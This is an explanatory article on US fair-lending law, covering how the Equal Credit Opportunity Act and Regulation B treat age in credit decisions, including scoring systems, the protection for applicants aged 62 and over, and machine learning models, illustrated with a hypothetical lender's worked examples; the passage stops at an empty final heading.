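# Age discrimination in automated lending under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act

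## The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and how credit scoring works

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is a US federal law that prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants on grounds that include race, sex and age. Congress passed it in 1974 and widened it in 1976. It applies to every kind of credit, including business loans, credit cards and mortgages.

The rules treat age differently from the other prohibited grounds. A lender that ranks applicants with a statistical score may never add or subtract points for race, but it may do so for age if the scoring system is statistically sound. Even then, it may not lower a 67-year-old's score because of age, even if its own records show that borrowers of that age repay less often than 45-year-olds. These rules come from *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* and the accompanying definitions, published by the Consumer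 Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, or the Bureau), the federal agency that now writes the regulation under the Act.

The rules are fairly easy to apply to age itself, since anyone with access to a scoring system can check whether age is one of its variables. They are harder to apply to features that rise or fall with age. For example, nobody aged 22 has a twenty-year credit history, and many people's income drops when they retire. A lender can score applicants on length of credit history and income without using their date of birth.

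### From sex and marital status to age

In the 1950s and 1960s, Americans came to rely on credit for large purchases, and individual loan officers decided who got it. Statistical methods for estimating risk existed, but few lenders used them systematically, according to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022). This left room for loan officers' personal bias. Some of the unfairness was also company policy. Witnesses at congressional hearings described lenders that required single women to find a male co-signer for a mortgage.

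When enacted on October 28, 1974, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covered only sex and marital status. In findings printed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, Congress wrote that lenders should make credit "equally available to all creditworthy customers without regard to sex or marital status". The Fair Housing Act of 1968 already prohibited mortgage lenders from rejecting applicants for being Black, but ECOA did not yet prohibit this kind of discrimination in other lending, such as car loans.

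The House voted to widen the law in June 1975, months before the original version had even taken effect. Congress, in the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, then replaced the Act's central section with the one that still governs. It became law on March 23, 1976, and the new section took effect a year later. Since then a lender may not discriminate on any of these grounds, which Regulation B calls prohibited bases:

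- race, color, religion or national origin
- sex or marital status
- age, as long as the applicant can legally make a contract
- the fact that some or all of the applicant's income comes from a public assistance program
- the fact that the applicant has in good faith exercised a right under the Consumer Credit Protection Act, the larger statute of which ECOA forms one title

The Act lets a lender refuse someone too young to sign a binding contract. It protects all applicants old enough to do so from age discrimination, so a 24-year-old can file a complaint just as a 67-year-old can. Only applicants aged 62 or over, whom the regulation calls elderly, have extra protection against losing points for their age.

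The ban on discrimination based on public assistance income also matters to older applicants, because the official commentary to the regulation, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, counts Social Security as public assistance, along with food stamps and unemployment compensation. A lender that turned down a retiree because her income came from Social Security would be discriminating on a prohibited basis even if it didn't know her age.

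In the same 1976 text, Congress made age a prohibited basis but listed ways lenders could still use it, including scoring it in a sound statistical system. It gave no such permission for race, color, religion, national origin or sex. The Bureau's commentary on scoring systems accordingly states, "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable."

The 1976 amendments also gave applicants who are refused credit a right to the specific reasons. A creditor must tell an applicant its decision within thirty days of receiving a completed application.

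### Who must comply, and who writes and enforces the rules

The statute leaves much of the detail to a regulator, which sets it out in Regulation B. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the first version in 1975 and revised it in 1977 to cover the new grounds, according to the history in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the CFPB and made it responsible for the regulation from July 21, 2011. When the CFPB (2011) reissued the regulation that December, it copied the Board's text almost entirely and imposed no new duties on lenders.

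The Federal Reserve Board still writes the rules for certain car dealers, whom Congress placed outside the Bureau's authority. Its older text, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026. For nearly everyone else, Regulation B means the Bureau's version and the official comments it publishes with that version.

Regulation B applies to "all methods of credit evaluation", according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.1 Authority, scope and purpose*, so lenders must comply with it whether a person or a scoring system evaluates the application.

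The law defines applicants and creditors broadly. Under the U.S. Code (2011), an applicant is anyone who asks for new, renewed or continued credit, or who uses an existing account to borrow past its limit. Regulation B adds people who already have credit and anyone who may become liable for the debt, so the protection continues after the lender pays out the money. The regulation defines a creditor as anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, including decisions on price and other terms. This can include an investor who never meets the applicant but tells the lender whether it would buy the loan. Car dealers and real estate brokers who only refer applicants to lenders count as creditors only for the general bans on discriminating against applicants and discouraging them from applying. A lender that uses someone else's scoring system is still responsible for validating it on its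 own borrowers.

Which agency enforces the Act against a lender depends mainly on the lender's charter and size. The Department of Justice's *The Equal Credit Opportunity Act* lists the Bureau as the regulator for banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets. Smaller banks come under the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has authority over creditors that the U.S. Code does not assign to another agency, including retailers and finance companies. The Justice Department can sue a lender that engages in a pattern or practice of discrimination, but it does not sue over a single refusal of credit.

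Applicants can themselves sue within five years of the violation, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities*. A successful applicant recovers actual damages, legal costs and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, punitive damages are limited to $500,000 or 1 percent of the creditor's net worth, whichever is less. These limits have not changed since 1976. The 1976 text also protects a creditor that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later invalidates the rule, so lenders have a strong reason to follow changes to Regulation B.

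### How a score becomes a decision

Regulation B defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates an applicant mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction. The lender identifies which facts on past borrowers' applications were associated with repayment and assumes that new applicants with the same facts will behave in much the same way.

Take a hypothetical finance company, Larkfield Credit, which makes personal loans of $10,000. It pulls the records of 20,000 loans that it made a few years ago and sorts them into two piles, counting a loan as a default if the borrower ever fell 90 days behind. For each loan it notes three things that it knew on the day of the application: the length of the borrower's credit history, the borrower's income, and the share of the available credit limit that the borrower was using. It divides each feature into three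 bands. Then it fits a standard statistical model, logistic regression, which chooses a weight for each band so that the estimates match the actual record of repayment as closely as possible:

log(odds of repayment) = constant + history weight + income weight + usage weight

The odds are the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. Logarithms are awkward to work with at a loan desk, so Larkfield converts the weights to points. It sets the scale so that 200 points mean odds of 10 to 1 and every further 20 points double the odds:

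score = 200 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 10)

The estimated chance of default is 1 ÷ (1 + odds). At 200 points it is 1 in 11, or about 9%. At 220 points it is 1 in 21, a little under 5%. The finished scorecard looks like this:

| Feature | Fewest points | Middle | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | under 3 years: 40 | 3 to 10 years: 60 | over 10 years: 80 |
| Annual income | under $35,000: 50 | $35,000 to $75,000: 65 | over $75,000: 80 |
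| Share of credit limit used | over 60%: 30 | 30% to 60%: 55 | under 30%: 80 |

To decide who gets a loan, Larkfield needs a cutoff as well as the table, and it calculates the cutoff from its accounts. Suppose it earns $600 on a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default. Ten repaid loans then cover one default, so lending breaks even when the odds of repayment are 10 to 1, and Larkfield approves everyone with 200 points or more. If its own borrowing costs rose and the profit on a repaid loan fell to $300, the break-even odds would be 20 to 1 and the cutoff would rise to 220. Larkfield would then reject applicants between 200 and 220 whom it would have approved before, although neither they nor the model had changed.

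Three people apply to Larkfield. The first is 24, with two years of credit history, an income of $48,000 and 20% of her credit limit in use. She scores 40 + 65 + 80 = 185, and Larkfield refuses her. The second is 45, with twenty years of history, an income of $60,000 and 45% of the limit in use, and scores 80 + 65 + 55 = 200, just above the cutoff. The third is 67 and retired, with forty years of history, a pension of $32,000 and 45% of her limit in use. Larkfield counts the pension in full, since the CFPB does not let lenders discount income because it comes from a pension, but the amount still puts her in the lowest income band. She scores 80 + 50 + 55 = 185, and Larkfield refuses her too.

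Both refusals rest on an estimated default risk of about 14%, because roughly one in seven past borrowers with 185 points defaulted. The scorecard cannot identify which applicants with that score would default. The estimate is also limited by Larkfield's repayment records, which cover only the people it lent to. If it used to refuse most applicants in their early twenties, it has little evidence about how likely they are to default now. Predictions can also become less accurate as borrowers change. The CFPB expects a lender to keep checking a statistically sound system, for example by comparing the rate of late payment in each score range with the predicted rate, and to adjust the system when the predictions drift from actual results.

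Real systems can be much larger than Larkfield's. Kumar and colleagues describe a growing use of machine learning, sometimes with data that traditional credit scoring left out. The online lender Upstart, for instance, used information about applicants' education. A machine learning model may combine its features in ways that no table of points could show, but its output can still be an estimate of default risk. A lender can use a cutoff to approve or deny applicants based on that estimate, as Larkfield does, or use the estimate to set the interest rate.

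### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Larkfield's scorecard does not include age, but the 24-year-old lost points for a short credit history and the 67-year-old lost points for a small pension. US discrimination law provides two ways to analyze results like these.

Disparate treatment means treating an applicant less favorably on a prohibited basis. Larkfield would do this if a loan officer waived the cutoff for a 45-year-old with 185 points but refused to waive it for the 67-year-old because of her age.

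A neutral practice has a disparate impact when it affects a protected group unequally without justification. Larkfield's income bands might have a disparate impact if they led it to refuse far more older applicants than younger ones but barely improved its predictions of default.

The CFPB's 2026 rule, in force since July 21, rejects disparate impact as a ground for liability under ECOA. In August the FTC, which would have authority over a finance company like Larkfield, also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB over the rule on October 29, 2026, in the federal district court in Massachusetts. The National Consumer Law Center, which alongside the Legal Defense Fund represents the two groups, announced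 the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

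## When a lender may consider an applicant's age

The dispute over disparate impact concerns neutral practices, such as Larkfield's income bands. Both sides agree that ECOA forbids a lender to treat an applicant worse because of her age. But Congress attached a condition and three exceptions to that ban that determine how a lender may use an applicant's date of birth.

### Who the ban protects

The Act prohibits discrimination based on age "provided the applicant has the capacity to contract". In most states, people can make a binding contract from age 18. A 17-year-old who borrows money can usually cancel the agreement, which is why a lender may turn minors away. The Senate banking committee's report on the 1976 amendments, preserved in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), calls lenders "obviously free" to require that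 applicants have reached the age of majority.

The ban protects adults of every age, so it is broader than the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects only workers aged 40 or older. An employer that turns down a 25-year-old for being too young does not violate that Act.

ECOA's ban on age discrimination applies only to a person's age. The House banking committee gave the example of a three-week-old business that is refused a loan because it is new. The business has no claim under ECOA, but its owner would have one if the lender had refused the loan because of the owner's age.

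The ban still applies after the lender opens an account. In July 1976 the Federal Reserve Board proposed that lenders could not close an account, change its terms or demand a new application merely because the customer had retired or reached a certain age. The lender would first need some sign that the customer could not or would not repay, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments* (1976). The CFPB takes the same approach in its current comments, which give ending an account because the customer is 60 as an example of a violation.

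### The three exceptions

Under the U.S. Code, a lender does not discriminate when it does any of the following:

- asks an applicant's age to determine the amount and likely continuance of her income, her credit history, or another "pertinent element of credit-worthiness"
- uses a statistically sound scoring system that considers age, as long as the system does not count an elderly applicant's age against her
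- asks about or considers an elderly applicant's age in order to lend to her on that account

A lender can rely on the scoring exception only if its system passes Regulation B's tests of statistical soundness. Any other way of evaluating applicants is a judgmental system under Regulation B, whether a loan officer or a computer makes the decision. A lender with a judgmental system may use age only under the first or third exception.

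### Judging applicants one at a time

In a judgmental system, a lender may not base its decision or its terms on age or on information that relates only to age. But it may use age to interpret other information about the applicant. The CFPB requires lenders to do this case by case and gives three examples.

A lender may consider how long an applicant has until retirement. Suppose a 60-year-old who earns $60,000 a year asks for a 15-year loan and plans to retire at 67 on a pension of $32,000 a year. The lender may ask whether the pension will cover the payments for the last eight years. It must not rate her lower on the grounds that retired people in general have trouble with their payments, since Regulation B requires lenders to assess retirement income from the applicant's actual circumstances, not from statistics about a group.

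A lender may also consider age when assessing the value of the security for a long loan. The CFPB accepts that an elderly applicant might not qualify for a 30-year mortgage with 5 percent down, though she might with a larger down payment or a shorter loan. On a $300,000 house, a borrower who puts 5 percent down starts with $15,000 of equity, the part of the house's value that exceeds the debt. If she died soon afterwards and the lender had to spend $25,000 to take over and sell the house, it would lose about $10,000. With 20 percent down, her $60,000 of equity would cover the cost.

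Life expectancy is a statistic about people of a given age, so the mortgage example comes close to letting a lender judge an applicant by her age group. It stays within the rule because the security is weak. The Senate committee, in its report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library file, saw no justification for refusing an adequately secured mortgage because the borrower might die before the end of the term. It compared two elderly applicants, one who wants to buy a condominium with 5 percent down and one who wants $10,000 for home improvements and offers a $50,000 homesite as security, and thought the second ought to qualify. The House committee considered a 35-year mortgage for an 85-year-old and concluded that the lender's right to refuse it would depend on whether the refusal was reasonable. It added that lenders should consider that most borrowers pay off their mortgages early.

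In the CFPB's remaining example, age can help the applicant. A lender may take into account that a young applicant with eight months in a job has only just started working. It may also excuse an elderly applicant's short time at an address if the applicant has recently retired and moved out of a longtime home.

Many lenders combine a score with a person's judgment. The CFPB allows these lenders to score age, but the person may not then consider age directly. Suppose Larkfield added age to its scorecard, the system passed the tests for soundness, and the 24-year-old's score fell from 185 to 175. A loan officer who then reviewed her cash flow could not count her age against her again, but could still use it to interpret her eight months in a job.

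### Favoring people aged 62 and over

Any lender may favor applicants aged 62 or over because of their age, whatever system it uses to evaluate applicants. The lender can approve them more readily or offer them better terms, and it does not have to show that they need the help.

Many reverse mortgages are open only to people aged 62 or over, and the CFPB treats that minimum as a permitted way of favoring the elderly. A reverse mortgage lends a homeowner money against the value of the home, and the borrower normally repays nothing until she dies, moves out permanently, transfers the title or reaches a fixed end date.

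Age also affects how much the lender pays out on a reverse mortgage. If two women aged 65 and 85 own identical houses, the lender will usually offer the younger one less, because it expects to wait longer for repayment while interest builds up. Here the lender relies on a different exception, which allows it to use age to determine a pertinent element of creditworthiness, such as the size of the monthly payments or the likely date of repayment.

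### Programs for younger people

The exception for the elderly covers only applicants aged 62 and over. The CFPB allows a lender to favor younger applicants because of their age only through a special purpose credit program. A discount for people under 30, for example, would mean a higher price for a 50-year-old, whom ECOA also protects from age discrimination. A program for people aged 55 and over also falls outside the exception, because some of them are under 62.

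A special purpose credit program may restrict loans to a particular group without breaking the ban. Congress allowed three kinds: programs that a law expressly authorizes for economically disadvantaged people, programs that a nonprofit runs for its members or for disadvantaged people, and programs that a for-profit lender runs to meet "special social needs". It left the standards for the for-profit programs to the regulator.

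The CFPB's 2026 rule tightened those standards. A for-profit lender may no longer choose participants in a special purpose program by race, color, national origin or sex. It may still choose them by age, for example by limiting a program to people under 30, but this is now much harder to justify. The lender must write a plan that gives evidence of the need and explains why the program has to select people by age. For each borrower, it must also have evidence that her age would have kept her from getting such credit without the program. Previously, it was enough that the group would probably be refused credit or pay more for it. A bank that would have lent to 22-year-olds anyway, but at a higher interest rate, can no longer use such a program to give them a lower one.

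Consumer groups objected that no lender would accept these conditions, since qualifying would require it to state that it would otherwise break the law by refusing people because of a protected trait. The CFPB replied that the exemption exists to permit what ECOA would otherwise forbid, so a lender that wants to use it should explain why the trait makes credit unavailable.

The objection is weaker for age than it would be for religion, since a lender can sometimes lawfully refuse a young adult because of her age. Suppose Larkfield's scoring system lawfully took 15 points from applicants under 25, and a 22-year-old scored 190. Without the deduction she would have scored 205 and cleared the cutoff of 200. Larkfield could show that it refused her because of her age, which might satisfy the CFPB. It could also drop the deduction, which would be simpler than running a special program to undo it.

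Larkfield would struggle to produce this evidence without age in its scorecard. The 24-year-old in the original example lost points for her two-year credit history, and a 45-year-old with the same history would have lost just as many. Larkfield could help her more easily with a program for anyone with less than three years of credit history. The CFPB confirmed that a program open to people of every age, race and sex needs no special status, as long as its criteria are not a proxy or pretext for a protected trait.

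The new conditions apply only if a for-profit organization offers the program or takes part in it. A credit union, which is a nonprofit, could still design a loan for its younger members without proving that each borrower would have been refused because of her age.

### Credit cards for people under 21

Since the Credit Card Act of 2009, federal law has required card issuers to apply a stricter test to applicants under 21. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.51 Ability to Pay*, an issuer must consider whether every applicant can afford the minimum payments. Applicants under 21 must also apply in writing and either show that they can make those payments independently or have someone aged 21 or over agree to be liable for the debt.

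The word "independently" matters most for people who live on someone else's earnings. Suppose two students, aged 20 and 22, have no income, and each lives with a partner who pays the household bills. The issuer may count the partner's income for the 22-year-old if she can reasonably expect to have access to it, but the CFPB does not let the issuer do this for the 20-year-old. An issuer may also choose to consider only independent income for all applicants.

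The CFPB created this difference when it relaxed the rule for applicants 21 or older. Its regulation had required applicants of every age to have an independent ability to pay. In *Truth in Lending (Regulation Z)*, its 2012 proposal to change the test, the agency acknowledged that Congress had expressly required this only of applicants under 21. In its 2013 final rule, the CFPB kept the independent test for people under 21 and made clear that applying it to them does not violate Regulation B.

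The card rule does not otherwise suspend the ban on age discrimination, so an issuer still cannot reject a 19-year-old because of her age if she has enough income of her own. While drafting the rule, the Federal Reserve Board also explained that an issuer that accepts cosigners for older applicants must accept them for applicants under 21 (quoted in *Reg Z Proposal*, a notice from the credit union trade group NAFCU).

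### Why Congress treated age differently

The table compares age with four other prohibited bases under the current Regulation B. The last column covers special purpose programs run by for-profit lenders.

| Prohibited basis | Can a scoring system give points for it? | Can a loan officer consider it? | Can a for-profit program require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes, in a sound system that does not penalize people aged 62 or over | Yes, to assess a pertinent element of creditworthiness or to favor someone aged 62 or over | Yes, with evidence for each borrower; no special program is needed to favor people aged 62 or over |
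| Public assistance income | No | Only to assess a pertinent element, such as how long the benefits will last | Yes, with evidence for each borrower |
| Marital status | No | Only to establish the lender's legal rights, such as a spouse's claim to the collateral | Yes, with evidence for each borrower |
| Sex | No | No | No |
| Race | No | No | No |

The treatment of age is unusual, as a comparison with sex shows. The CFPB forbids lenders to use aggregate statistics about which groups of people are likely to have children and lose income as a result, however accurate those statistics are. But a lender may use age in a score if its statistics are accurate.

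Age discrimination was a central concern for Congress in 1976. Witnesses at the Senate hearings complained about the treatment of older people more than about any other abuse, according to the committee reports in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library file. The House committee found that lenders commonly stopped granting credit at around 65. One bank made its overdraft customers agree to stop writing checks on those accounts once they turned 64. Some lenders said insurers would not sell life insurance to cover older borrowers' debts, but the House committee answered that few loans required it.

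The committee also printed figures from Montgomery Ward, a department store chain that sold on credit. They show how much of the money its customers owed the company wrote off each year:

| Customer's age | Share of balances written off in a year |
|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 3.98% |
| 25 to 29 | 3.76% |
| 30 to 34 | 2.89% |
| 35 to 44 | 1.76% |
| 45 to 54 | 1.12% |
| 55 to 64 | 0.87% |
| 65 and over | 1.11% |

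The committee used these figures to argue that older people were good customers. The figures support that, although they come from a single retailer and are not adjusted for income or anything else that changes with age. They also suggest why lenders wanted to keep age in their scoring systems. The retailer wrote off the balances of its youngest customers at more than four times the rate for those aged 55 to 64. Losses then rose by about a quarter after 65, so a score based only on these figures could have given a 70-year-old fewer points than a 60-year-old.

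Lenders told the Senate committee that age was one of the best predictors among the eight to twelve characteristics in a typical scoring system. Some senators disliked judging an applicant by the records of other people who resembled her, but most of the committee thought that a carefully built score was fairer than a loan officer's impressions. But they considered race, color, religion and national origin "totally unrelated to creditworthiness" and allowed no exceptions for scoring.

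Predictive value cannot fully explain why the Act lets lenders score age but not public assistance income. The Senate bill would have let lenders score both, while the House bill would have allowed neither. Negotiators from the two chambers kept scoring for age, dropped it for public assistance, and added the rule against giving an elderly applicant's age a negative value. They explained that their main concern was to keep scoring systems from putting elderly applicants at a disadvantage.

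The compromise left lenders free to favor the elderly, but not other age groups. The House committee had wanted lenders to be free to favor any age group, and mentioned existing programs for "young homemakers" and newlyweds. The Senate committee had also approved of programs for young adults, as long as they didn't reduce the credit available to other applicants. Under the compromise, a lender could deduct points from a 22-year-old for her age if its data supported this, but it would need a special purpose program to favor her for it.

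## Scoring systems that use age and the rule for applicants aged 62 and over

A lender can deduct points from a 22-year-old applicant because of her age only if its scoring system meets four conditions in Regulation B. A model that ignores age does not have to meet any of them, according to BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, a guide for bank compliance staff.

BankersOnline points out that the conditions date from the mid-1970s, when credit scoring was still a young field. They suit a points table that a lender rebuilds every few years, but a lender that uses machine learning might retrain its model every month. Regulation B does not mention retraining, so the lender has to work out what each condition requires when it retrains.

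### The four conditions for scoring age

The system must draw on data that compare creditworthy with noncreditworthy applicants, all of whom applied within what the CFPB's definition calls a "reasonable preceding period of time". Frequent retraining helps keep the data recent, but repayment takes time to observe. Larkfield counts a loan as a default when the borrower falls 90 days behind, so a loan made last month cannot have defaulted yet. If Larkfield added last month's loans to the training data as successes, the model would learn that the newest applicants are the safest. Larkfield would have to leave those loans out until they were, say, a year old, so even a model retrained yesterday would be based on people who applied at least a year ago.

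Retraining can also entrench a mistake, because Larkfield has repayment records only for the people it lent to. If the March version scores 22-year-olds too low, Larkfield will lend to few of them and have little data for correcting the error in later versions.

A lender that used a general-purpose language model to judge applications would probably fail the data condition, because developers don't build such models by comparing borrowers who repaid with borrowers who did not.

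The second condition is that the lender must have developed the system to evaluate creditworthiness in line with its legitimate business interests, which include reducing bad debt and operating costs. A model that predicts default clearly qualifies. A model that uses age to predict who will accept a high interest rate without shopping around probably does not, because it measures willingness to pay rather than ability to repay. If Larkfield set its automatic retraining software to maximize revenue per customer instead of predicting default, the features and most of the code might stay the same, but Larkfield could no longer assume that the system met this condition.

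The lender must also develop and validate the system using accepted statistical principles and methods. Regulation B does not list those methods, so it does not rule out machine learning. Validation usually means testing the model on borrowers whose records were not used to build it, because a flexible model can fit quirks in its training data and then predict poorly for new applicants.

The CFPB's comments do not make clear how the validation requirement applies to a model that changes every month. If each version is a new system, the lender must validate it before using it to score age. If each version only adjusts the existing system, periodic checks may be enough. A cautious lender would test every version on recent loans kept out of the training data, and would keep the old version running until the new one passed. It would also need to replace the test loans from time to time, because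 a lender that picks the best of thirty versions on the same 500 loans is picking partly by luck.

Finally, the lender must revalidate the system periodically and adjust it when its predictions weaken. The CFPB sets no timetable, but expects revalidation often enough to meet professional statistical standards. Besides comparing predicted with actual late payments, it suggests checking whether recent applicants still resemble the ones on whom the lender validated the system. Lenders often do this with a figure called the population stability index:

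index = sum over score ranges of (share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

Suppose the scores of Larkfield's applicants have changed as follows:

| Score | Share of applicants at validation | Share now |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 40% | 55% |
| 200 to 219 | 35% | 30% |
| 220 and over | 25% | 15% |

The three rows contribute 0.048, 0.008 and 0.051, for an index of about 0.11. By a common rule of thumb, an index under 0.1 means the population is stable, and one over 0.25 means it has changed seriously. Larkfield should find out why more of its applicants now score below 200, but it does not need to rebuild the system on this evidence alone.

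Retraining does not replace these checks. A new version may fit last year's loans closely and still misjudge this year's applicants.

### Buying a system or pooling data

A lender may buy a scoring system or the data to build one, and the data may come from several lenders. The system must still meet all four conditions. If a lender has too few loan records to validate the system at the start, it must do so with its own borrowers' records once it has enough. The CFPB does not specify how many records are enough.

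If the system then fails, it is no longer statistically sound "for that creditor" under the CFPB's definition. Two lenders can therefore buy the same model and be subject to different rules. For example, a vendor might train a model, with age among its features, on loans from twenty large banks. The model may predict defaults well at another large bank but badly at a credit union whose members mostly work at one factory. The bank could then continue to score age, while the credit union would have to stop, although it could use a version of the model without age.

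Small lenders may struggle to evaluate a model that the vendor replaces every quarter. A credit union that makes 300 loans a year, of which 5% default, sees about four defaults a quarter, far too few to judge a version by the loans it approved. The credit union could instead keep several years of application records and run each new version on all of them, provided the vendor has not trained the model on the same loans.

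### No fewer points after 62

A system that passes these tests may score age, but it may not assign a "negative factor or value" to the age of an applicant who is 62 or older. The CFPB's definition of that phrase sets two minimums. An elderly applicant must get at least as many points for her age as the lender's own experience justifies. She must also get at least as many as the younger age group that the lender treats best:

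points for ages 62 and over ≥ the larger of (points that the data support, most points for any younger group)

Suppose Larkfield adds age to its scorecard and refits the other weights so that 200 points still mean repayment odds of 10 to 1.

| Age | Points that the data support | Points that Larkfield may give |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 to 34 | 18 | 18 |
| 35 to 49 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 to 61 | 30 | 30 |
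| 62 and over | 28 | 30 or more |

The data support giving elderly applicants two points fewer than applicants aged 50 to 61, and Montgomery Ward's losses similarly rose slightly after age 65. Larkfield must still give elderly applicants at least 30 points. The average of the younger groups' points would not be enough, because the CFPB requires Larkfield to match "the most favored class of nonelderly applicants".

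A 67-year-old who earns 170 points on the other features would score 198 with 28 points for age, and Larkfield would refuse her. With 30 points for age, she scores 200 and gets the loan. Her estimated odds of repayment are still those of a 198-point applicant, about 9.3 to 1, so Larkfield expects to lose about $39 on her $10,000 loan. The rule would cost Larkfield more if the gap in age points were wider. If the data had supported only 20 points for the elderly, an applicant whom the rule raised to exactly 200 would have odds of 7.1 to 1, and Larkfield would expect to lose about $218 on the loan.

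The minimum can also be higher than 30. If the data supported 33 points for the elderly, Larkfield would have to give them at least 33. It could give them 40, since any system may favor people aged 62 or over.

The definition compares elderly applicants with younger ones, not with each other. If the data supported 33 points for ages 62 to 69 and 25 for ages 70 and over, Larkfield could apparently give 33 points to a 65-year-old and 30 to a 75-year-old.

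The minimum number of points for the elderly depends heavily on how the lender divides younger applicants into age bands. If Larkfield split its band for ages 50 to 61 in two, and the data supported 28 points up to age 55 and 32 points after that, the minimum would rise to 32. If it merged everyone from 35 to 61 into one band worth 27 points, the minimum would fall to 28, the figure that the data support for the elderly. Neither change would affect anyone's chance of repaying. A lender may be tempted to use broad bands to lower the minimum, though it would have to defend them as statistically sound.

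Retraining the system can also change the minimum. If next month's version gave 34 points to applicants aged 50 to 61, Larkfield would have to give elderly applicants at least 34 from the day it started using that version.

### Separate scorecards for different ages

Some lenders give no points for age but use it to decide which scorecard to apply. A short credit history is normal at 24 and unusual at 45, so it may be a weaker sign of risk in a young applicant. A separate scorecard for young applicants can allow for that.

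Suppose Larkfield goes back to its original scorecard, without points for age, and uses it for everyone aged 30 or over. It builds a new scorecard for people under 30, which gives 60 points instead of 40 for a credit history of less than three years. The 24-year-old whom Larkfield refused with 185 points now scores 205 and gets her loan. Then a 67-year-old widow applies with the same record: two years of credit in her own name, an income of $48,000 and 20% of her credit limit in use. She scores 185 on the scorecard for applicants aged 30 or over, and Larkfield refuses her.

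The two women differ only in age. The CFPB still does not treat this system as scoring age, because the card that covers the elderly also covers a wide range of younger people. The widow gets the same score as a 45-year-old with her record would. The ban on negative values therefore does not apply.

If Larkfield adds a third card for applicants aged 62 and over, its system will score age, because it places the elderly in a narrow age range. Larkfield must then ensure that the system does not assign a negative value to the age of elderly applicants "as a class". It could check by scoring all its elderly applicants on each of the three cards. The widow might get 35 points for her short history on the new card, against 40 on the card for ages 30 to 61, while elderly applicants with long histories might gain from the change. The CFPB does not explain how to weigh such gains against losses. The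 comparison would also seem to include the card for people under 30, on which the widow would score 205. Larkfield did not have to match that score when it had only two cards.

The line between a wide range and a narrow one is also uncertain. The CFPB gives people in their twenties or younger as an example of a narrow range, and a card for everyone aged 30 or over is plainly wide. A card for people aged 50 and over could count as either, so a lender using one would be safer treating it as a system that scores age.

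### Models in which age has no fixed number of points

Separate scorecards are a simple case of what statisticians call an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. On Larkfield's points table for age, being 67 is worth 30 points to everybody. In many machine learning models, the effect of age can vary between applicants. A common kind combines hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorts applicants by a series of questions. A question about age may come up only for applicants who already use most of their credit limit. Age then has no single number of points that a lender could compare between groups.

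Suppose a model of this kind gives the following scores to applicants who are alike in everything except age and credit use:

| Share of credit limit used | Age 30 | Age 45 | Age 58 | Age 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 205 | 212 | 214 | 222 |
| 70% | 188 | 199 | 204 | 196 |

If half of the applicants are in each row, the average score is 209 at both 58 and 67, which is higher than at 30 or 45. Elderly applicants therefore lose nothing on average, but Larkfield refuses a 67-year-old who uses 70% of her limit, even though it would have approved her at 58.

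One way to apply the rule is to rescore every elderly applicant at each age from 18 to 61 and leave the rest of her application unchanged. If any of those 44 scores is higher than her own, the lender raises her to the highest of them. With s for the model's score, a for her age and x for her other features:

final score = the larger of s(a, x) and the highest s(b, x) for b = 18, 19, …, 61

The 67-year-old who uses 70% of her limit would score at least 204, and Larkfield would approve her. For a plain points table, the test gives the same result as the CFPB's rule because no younger age adds more than 30 points.

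This test is an interpretation of the rule. It does not appear in Regulation B or the CFPB's comments, and a lender could argue that it is too strict. The definition of a negative value compares the elderly with a "class" of younger applicants, and the comment on separate scorecards also refers to the elderly as a class. On that view, the averages in the table would satisfy the law. But Regulation B protects "the age of an elderly applicant", in the singular, and defines discrimination as treating an applicant less favorably than others. The negotiators who wrote the 1976 compromise also wanted to keep scoring systems from disadvantaging elderly applicants, and an applicant who would have been approved at 58 can fairly say that her age put her at a disadvantage. The wording supports either view, but the stricter one is safer for a lender, because a model that passes the test for every elderly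 applicant also passes it on average.

The test also has practical problems. A lender cannot sensibly rescore a 67-year-old with forty years of credit history as a 20-year-old, because no 20-year-old has such a history. The model's training data contain no such case, so the score may be almost arbitrary. The lender could limit the test to ages at which the record is possible, but this might lower the applicant's minimum, and the CFPB has given no guidance on it. If the model's scores also vary randomly from one age to the next, the highest of the 44 scores will partly reflect chance, and the lender will raise elderly applicants' scores more than its data justify.

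The lender must also decide what to hold constant. If the model uses a feature calculated from the date of birth, such as the applicant's age when she opened her first account, that feature should change along with her age. Her credit history and income would stay the same, although both are correlated with age.

A lender could avoid most of this by building the model so that, all else equal, the score never falls as age rises. Then no elderly applicant would score higher if they were younger. The model would need no correction afterward, but it would lose some accuracy wherever repayment worsens with age.

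Either approach addresses only the comparison between older and younger applicants. The lender must also score elderly applicants' age as favorably as its experience justifies. To check this, it can compare predicted and actual default rates for elderly borrowers alone, using their scores before any correction. If the model predicts that 9% of those with 200 points will default and only 6% do, it may be scoring their age too low.

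### The reasons a lender must give

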